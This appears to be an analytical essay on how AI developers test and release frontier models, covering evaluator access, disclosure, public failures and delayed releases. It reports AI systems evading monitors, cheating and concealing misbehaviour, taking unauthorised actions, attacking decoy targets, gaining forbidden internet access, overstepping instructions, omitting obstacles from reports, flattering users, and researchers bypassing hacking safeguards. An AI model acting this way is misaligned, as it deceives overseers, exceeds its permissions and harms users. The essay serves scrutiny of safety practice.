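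Small updates make it harder to judge how much testing is enough. Three weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card as an appendix. A week later it added "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. A product built on a model the company has already tested needs fewer new tests than a new model does, and a few days might be enough. But an agent that runs continuously can fail in ways a short chat would not reveal, so the company needs to test what has changed even if the model is the same.

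### Access by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers must keep on good terms with developers. He called the short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks "downstream of this problem". When Chris Canal of EquiStamp mentioned the cost of the software flaws he would need for a harder hacking test, one leading AI company suggested letting its model search the open internet for new ones instead. That would be cheaper, but it would put other people's systems at risk.

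METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models. It also signs confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was about trade secrets, and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR calls the arrangement an excellent step forward but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

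A confidentiality agreement lets an evaluator see more, including the model's private reasoning, and METR used this access to report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. But the public learns only about the evaluations that companies agree to, and an evaluator that angers a developer may not get access to the next model.

Government testers also depend on developers for access to models. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and it changed its defences in response to their findings. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only non-American government organisation with access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Five months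 later, AISI reportedly got no early access to Mythos 5.1.

A critic could suspect that Anthropic was avoiding AISI because its tests had embarrassed the company. Weeks earlier, AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. The reason could also be innocent, because Anthropic had responded to those results by pausing some outside hacking tests while it tightened its containment and monitoring. Ticong does not settle on a reason. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

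In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. Developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings. Secrecy makes sense for tests of weapons knowledge, but it also means that a table like the one above can omit serious government testing.

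### What companies disclose

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) includes an early count of published safety results. The count covered the 50 highest-ranked models on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 releases, and drew on the reports, blog posts and model cards that accompanied them. Developers gave at least one quantitative safety result for 16 of the releases and none for the other 13.

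GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list, was among the 13. OpenAI's launch post described its safety measures but gave no results. The company had nonetheless tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, however hurriedly, as its representative told the Post, so the absence of published results is poor evidence that a model wasn't tested. A count taken on one day also misses results published later. METR dates its evaluation of GPT-4o to 7 August 2024, 86 days after the launch and two weeks after Röttger and colleagues finalized their list.

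Outsiders may learn little even from published safety results. For 11 of the 16 releases with such results, the developer used private test sets, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. The most common public test was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and developers often presented it as a measure of ability rather than safety.

A smaller comparison published in July 2025 set a higher bar. Bowen and colleagues looked at what developers had reported about seven systems and whether it included results both with and without safeguards. Only OpenAI's o1 clearly met that standard:

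| System | What the developer had reported |
|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Results with and without safeguards |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | A "medium" risk rating and a promise of a system card |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | Dangerous abilities in a version that seldom refuses |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | Results with safeguards only |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | A statement that it had found no meaningful help to attackers |
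| Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba) | Basic results with safeguards |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | No safety evaluation |

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, before publishing its system card. In the meantime, it gave users a risk rating without explaining how it had reached it. R1 is more worrying because DeepSeek cannot recall the weights it published. Outsiders could at least test those weights, whereas they need permission to test an unreleased model. Comparing one system in seven with 16 releases in 29 would not show a decline, because the two groups of researchers asked different questions about different models.

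By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish frontier safety policies, but METR counted twelve policies, so at least eight of the companies had not published one. All of the twelve except those from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA specify when or how often the company will test, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. A company could keep a promise to test before deployment by testing for a single afternoon.

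OpenAI disclosed much more about Astra than about GPT-4o. It published Astra's system card on the day of release, 3 September 2026, and included unfavorable findings. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, and its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the tests. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days, and people could have relied on them when choosing Astra for health questions. A company has little incentive to spend another week checking a system card if people judge it only by whether the card appears on time.

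Outside tests can reveal weaknesses that a developer's published results leave out. DeepSeek reported that its V4 model was competitive with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI chose its own benchmarks before seeing any results, and found that V4 did worse on some tests of reasoning and independent work that DeepSeek had not reported. This could happen even if DeepSeek hid nothing, since developers tend to tune a model for the tests they plan to publish.

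Outside findings can also be published too late to inform a user's first decision about a model. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. By then, OpenAI's own assessment had been public for more than three weeks. The publication date does not show when AISI ran the tests or when it told OpenAI the results.

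### Testing before there is a product

Some evaluators think just before release is the wrong time for outside testing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that a capable model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". If he is right, a month of outside tests between training and launch would protect customers but come too late for anyone the model could harm while it was still inside the company.

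METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also projected how fast OpenAI's models might improve, with a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that June, about 11 hours, is below this figure only if cheating counts as failure. Such a forecast lets evaluators finish part of the safety work before the next model exists, but it can fail without warning if a company finds a better training method.

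Outside evaluation can also be scheduled independently of release dates, so that a rival's launch cannot shorten it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March regardless of the companies' launch plans, and METR lists a second exercise for August to October.

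This arrangement has its own weaknesses. A company may change a model after the assessment, as the late bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows, so somebody still has to test the final version. Companies must also give outsiders much more access. METR's reviewers say a normal evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has simply learned to evade its monitors, because checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Chan adds that earlier tests and tighter containment would help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

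Testing during training could still make a short final testing period easier to justify. If outside testers had already examined earlier versions for two months, they might need only a week to confirm that the final one behaves similarly. A critic who knew only about that week could wrongly conclude that the company had rushed.

### Linking short tests to a rival's launch

When companies launch models often, their launches will commonly fall close together by chance. If a company has three rivals, and each releases a model every eight weeks on a schedule unrelated to anyone else's, the chance that a given rival's launch falls within three days of the company's own is 7/56, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.875³, or about 33%, so that share of the company's launches would seem to be reactions to a rival even if the company ignored what its rivals were doing.

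To show that competition shortens testing, a researcher would need four dates for each model: when testers received the final version, when the company originally planned to release it, when the company learned of a rival's launch, and when it released the model. The researcher would also have to compare updates of similar size from the same company. Launches that rivals announce in advance would provide the best test. If a company's testing periods shrink before announced events, such as Google's developer conference, but not before unexpected launches, competition is the likely reason. The public table has too few models for this comparison, and for most of them it gives only the length of testing.

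## Failures that appeared after release

When a model fails in public, outsiders can ask whether its maker should have caught the fault before release. Sometimes employees had noticed the fault and managers released the model anyway. In other cases nobody had noticed it, but additional routine testing would probably have found it. Both kinds of case support the critics. Faults that could hardly have come to light before millions of people used the product support the companies.

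### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

The best-documented failure came from a routine update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had changed the model's personality several times in its first year, and it began rolling out another change on 24 April 2025. The updated chatbot flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it even supported delusions.

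In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It did not mention that its own testers had been uneasy, but acknowledged this three days later in the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The fault began in reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

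Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Two engineers each make a change that raises the share of feedback by ten percentage points. The honest answer still wins by 7.1 to 6.9 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 and the model learns to flatter.

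OpenAI tested the combined update, which should have caught this. The automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the update while others kept the old version. But the A/B test was a weak check because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked. A longer A/B test would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

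A small trial would have been a poor way to find rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a trial with 10,000 people, that would be about seven, and the company would have counted them as satisfied if they enjoyed having the chatbot confirm their delusions.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launches. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

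Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the model in what they call a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the good numbers, and it decided to launch, which it has since called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the team never used the word in its formal feedback. But it would be strange for a review process to let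 the people who shape the chatbot's personality discuss a fault by name without the decision-makers hearing of it.

This case supports the critics because managers overrode a warning, even if it was vaguer than the employees remember, and because an ordinary test would probably have found the fault. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. OpenAI's written rules for its models had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025), but the company did not check whether the update complied with it.

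The evidence about motive is weaker. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version were more likely to come back each day, and that how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team. That is a commercial consideration, but nobody in either account describes a rival's launch or a deadline that cut the testing short, and OpenAI had the warning in time but gave it too little weight.

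OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, can block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates. These changes are sensible, and none depended on information that OpenAI could get only by releasing a model to 500 million weekly users.

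### Five other well-known failures

| Release | What failed | What came before | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Invented scientific facts and references | Meta tested it on scientific questions and warned that it could make things up | Took down the public demonstration after three days |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft, February 2023) | Made threats and declared its love in long conversations | Microsoft had run smaller trials | Limited conversations to five questions after ten days |
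| Gemini's images of people (Google, February 2024) | Drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian | Google had tuned it to show a range of people | Stopped it drawing people after about three weeks |
| AI Overviews (Google, May 2024) | Suggested putting glue on pizza | Google had run a year of trials with volunteers | Announced more than a dozen fixes about two weeks after launch |
| Grok (xAI, July 2025) | Praised Hitler in public posts | xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions | Removed the faulty instructions and apologised |

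Meta knew before release that Galactica, its model for helping scientists find and summarise research, could produce false output, and said so in the documentation. But every language model of the time made things up, and Meta offered this one as a free demonstration with a warning. Longer testing would only have confirmed the fault, so the objection is to presenting such a model as a scientific tool.

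Ordinary testing would probably have revealed Bing Chat's problems before release. Microsoft explained that the chatbot could become confused or easy to provoke after 15 or more questions, and a tester could have asked that many in an afternoon. Microsoft had apparently expected people to use the chatbot for search and had not prepared for two-hour conversations.

Google had adjusted Gemini so that a request for a picture of a doctor wouldn't always produce a white man, but it admitted that it hadn't allowed for requests where a range of people made no sense. A tester with a short list of historical prompts would have seen the problem. xAI instructed Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people, and could have tested the new instructions on a set of provocative posts before using them. Grok drew criticism again in January 2026 because users got it to make sexualised images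 of real women and children from their photographs. Anyone testing an image editor for misuse would try that very early.

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, provide the companies' best example of a failure that was hard to find before release. The advice to put glue on pizza came from an old joke on Reddit, and very few people would think to search for the question that produced it. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote afterwards that nothing quite matches having millions of people use a feature with many new searches. She is probably right about the pizza advice, but a tester could have found the general weakness, that the system sometimes presented jokes as facts, by feeding it a few hundred satirical pages.

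OpenAI made a similar argument about emotional dependence. In its second account of the April update, it said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Yet in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI's policy research team tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI may have learned from mass use how common such conversations were, but it knew about the danger before ChatGPT existed.

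None of these cases is a pure example of a fault that only mass use could reveal. This judgment may partly reflect hindsight, since it's easy to design the right test once the wrong answer is known. Google's testers had to guess which of millions of possible searches would produce one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. The cause is more complicated than a premature launch.

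Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on several other outlets, Amazon told senior officials about this on Thursday. One source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. On Friday the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending the model a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening, Washington time.

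The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique uncovered a small number of minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company's later and fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

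If those tests are sound, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had reason to want this result. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says nobody in the White House raised it with the company.

The government also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials say they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but a source close to the company says it was suddenly given 90 minutes. The order resulted from this dispute as well as the bypass, so it is poor evidence of how well Anthropic had tested Fable 5.

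Anthropic says its own staff, outside firms and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower ones.

Still, Amazon found a bypass within about two days, without needing millions of users. Perhaps earlier testers had seen something similar and thought it too minor to matter. If they had not, Anthropic might have gained more from inviting a few more teams than from giving the existing ones another month. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's computer security partners.

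The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did, so ordinary customers are inconvenienced by a fix that Anthropic considers barely necessary.

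In a separate controversy over Fable 5, Anthropic retreated from hidden limits on the model's abilities the day after launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had set the limits deliberately, so they were not a fault that more testing would have revealed, although consulting a few of the affected developers might have shown the company that they would object.

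### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

A company can also test one version of a model and release another. Meta did this when it tested the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights it published in April 2025.

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard on which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, cited a score of 1417 there for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

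Meta did not break an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena allowed customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its Llama 4 entry as experimental, but had not said that the score did not apply to the public version. LMArena changed its policy and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own company, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was unhappy with Meta's AI work, but this admission also reflects badly on an organisation he had helped to lead.

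*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in the month before the release. The leaderboard let a few favoured companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. On LMArena's scale, a 20-point lead implies winning about 53% of votes against a rival that is in fact equally good. Even this small lead can move a model up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close. Meta's versions also differed from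 one another, so Meta could select for charm to voters as well as for luck.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models that the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Critics still widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud, as Fortune (2026) recalled a year later.

The dispute is good evidence that competition for rankings distorted what Meta told the public about its tests. It is not evidence that Meta tested too little, since more time would have let it try more versions. It also concerns performance, so it doesn't show whether the model was safe. But safety results have the same weakness when a developer tests one version and releases another, because the results are for a model its users don't have.

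### What a list of failures leaves out

The well-known failures can't provide a failure rate, because journalists rarely cover chatbot updates that work and may miss some that don't. Singh and colleagues examined 243 publicly listed models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and only a handful of releases from that period became famous for going wrong. The rest were not necessarily well tested, and some may have failed without any journalist noticing, particularly if few people used them or the victims did not speak English. The well-known cases come mostly from large companies, which have the most users and get the most press attention.

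Counting incidents over time has a similar problem. If a company halves the rate at which its chatbot fails but triples the number of conversations, it will have 50% more failures. A critic who said that things were getting worse and a company that said its product was getting safer could both be right.

A failure also doesn't show why the company released the product when it did. Bing Chat's threats would have looked the same whether Microsoft was rushing to beat Google or hadn't thought to test long conversations. The GPT-4o update is the only one of the eight cases here with testimony about how the company weighed a warning against a commercial measure, and we have it because dozens of employees talked to reporters.

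### How well companies correct faults in use

Companies can repair an obvious fault quickly if they still control the model. OpenAI's staff watched early reactions to the April update for two days and decided by Sunday that it had gone wrong. They changed the chatbot's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a rollback to an earlier version that took about 24 hours. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly point to this speed.

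The repair was incomplete because it returned hundreds of millions of people to the version from late March, which was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman acknowledged the earlier sycophancy when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go further back because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming.

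OpenAI was much slower to deal with harm to users who believed the chatbot and so did not complain. In March 2025, Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign propaganda and child abuse material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less ready to agree with delusions, and it improved GPT-5 further in October. The replacement came at least five months after the first warning, compared with three days for the flattery that people were mocking online.

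Developers also fail to apply lessons from one product to the next. In 2023, Bing Chat, which was built on OpenAI's technology, sometimes went wrong in long conversations, and the episode prompted discussion inside OpenAI. In August 2025, after the Raine family had sued over their son's death, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That October, Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 safer, but still unable to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges.

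Users don't always push a company towards safety. Some people found GPT-5 cold and missed the old chatbot. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI's staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then, OpenAI had begun letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

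## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

Eleven months after the head of ChatGPT warned his staff about competitive pressure, OpenAI refused to release its newest flagship model because the model did not meet the company's safety standard. If commercial pressure always won, OpenAI would have shipped it. This is one of several cases in which a company held something back:

| Model | Reason | What the company held back | For how long | Main cost |
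|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | The three larger sizes | Up to nine months | Little, as it was not for sale |
| First Claude, 2022 | Fear of speeding up the race | The whole model | Until March 2023 | ChatGPT reached the public first |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | General release | About two months, until the related Fable 5 | Sales to the public |
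| GPT-5.6, 2026 | A US government request | General release | Until 9 July | A later start to general sales |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability and a security failure | The release and some training | Several weeks | Lost time, extra monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Overstepping its instructions and poor reporting | The whole model | 50 days, until its successor | Ground lost to rivals |

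### Restraint before the race

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. OpenAI used the delay to study how people might misuse the model, which had not failed a test. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI partnered with four research organisations and published samples of the models' writing so that others could build tools to detect it. Online discussion of misuse had declined by the May release.

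Some outsiders followed OpenAI's example, but a single group can undo a company's delay by publishing a similar model. A student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove that it could.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained a first version of Claude the year before and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic began offering Claude that March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its rivals' progress influenced when it released Claude, but nobody has shown that Anthropic cut a test short to catch up.

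### Opening a model to a chosen few

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. Restricting a release costs a company less than cancelling it, since those customers can still pay for the model. It also gives the company time to build safeguards like the filters on Fable 5, which was released to the public in June.

OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* attributes the request to security concerns. This is good evidence that a developer can delay a launch when officials ask, but weak evidence that OpenAI would have done so without the request.

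OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of its own test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first model to reach that level. The rating means the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found and exploited two more that nobody had known about.

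Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model in stages, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities. For everything else the stages were a few days apart, which left little time to learn from the first users.

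OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" rating, which would have prevented the release under the company's 2024 promise. The company now asked whether the safeguards around such a model reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and it decided that Astra's did. In a set of attempts to get round its limits on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitors sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

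### The pauses of August and September 2026

The Astra delay overlapped with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident in July, when unreleased models under test did harm outside OpenAI. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. It also says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the incident, which would mean that those products had stronger safeguards than the models it was testing.

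OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It also moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported for TIME on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Sam Altman presented the pause as fulfilling an old promise to act if models' abilities advanced faster than safety work. Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

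OpenAI also used the incident to build a better test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra in none. (OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for the older model in what appears to be the same test.) The drop is impressive, but Astra may have recognised the decoys. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as already highly aware of being evaluated.

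A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI said it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses in its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

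Eleven days was enough to find real faults, which suggests that OpenAI could have found them earlier if it had looked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a separate, earlier review had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its products' safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

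A pause in training does not necessarily delay a release. The LessWrong post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argued in September that such pauses would matter little, because GPT-6.1 already existed when OpenAI launched GPT-6 and a company could do most of the training for such a model in about a week. If that estimate is right, a developer that pauses for 11 days loses roughly one update.

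### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not stay reliably within what users had authorised and did not report well enough on the work it had done. She told CBS News there was a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult.

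OpenAI's decision to turn down the model is more telling because the model was better at something customers want, which is to keep going when it meets an obstacle. The same persistence can lead a model to do things without permission.

Jain gave no scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

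The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests (which check whether a model acts as people intend) but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

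There are innocent explanations. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, or it may have hidden something more important than an obstacle. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra also very rarely cheated. But without scores for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company had fixed the fault by November or had decided to accept some of it.

The delay probably weakened OpenAI's position against its rivals, since the cancelled GPT-6.1 might have narrowed their lead. On the combined index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 at the time of the November launch. GPT-6 Astra, until then OpenAI's best public model, scored about 57, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised that to 62. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports these figures but does not link the rivals' lead to the cancelled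 release.

Still, holding back at this point did OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old when OpenAI announced its decision, so the company had a new flagship to sell, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. Investors do not seem to have been put off, since OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic's decision in 2022 was harder, because it held back its only product rather than an update.

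### What moved the companies

A delay is better evidence of good routine testing if it comes before anything has gone wrong in public. GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos Preview were all held back before any public failure, although the first two decisions rested on general worries about misuse or a race between developers, not on a failed test. Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company finding a danger itself and restricting the release before any accident.

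The August training pause is weaker evidence because it followed the Hugging Face incident, and two employees say they had warned executives about monitoring months earlier. Astra's delayed release is harder to classify. OpenAI based its rating of the model's hacking ability on tests, and that rating would presumably have required stronger safeguards even without the July incident. But some of the safeguards and one of the most useful tests resulted from that incident.

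GPT-6.1 is also a mixed case. Jain described the kind of faults that testers find, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to the company's own researchers. However, OpenAI announced the decision a week after it had paused training and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so a launch that week would have been awkward regardless of the test results.

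The need to keep staff may also have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics had recently left.

It is unclear whether the planned stock market listings sped up releases or slowed them down. A company about to sell shares has reason to show growth, but also to avoid a scandal. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, but Bloomberg does not connect the delay with safety. GPT-6.2 came out only days before Anthropic's listing. The timing looks competitive but could be a coincidence.

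Lawsuits seem to have mattered least. Most cases against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT said to vulnerable people, while the delays of 2026 concern hacking and unauthorised actions. None of the delays in the table came from a finding that a chatbot responds badly to suicidal users.

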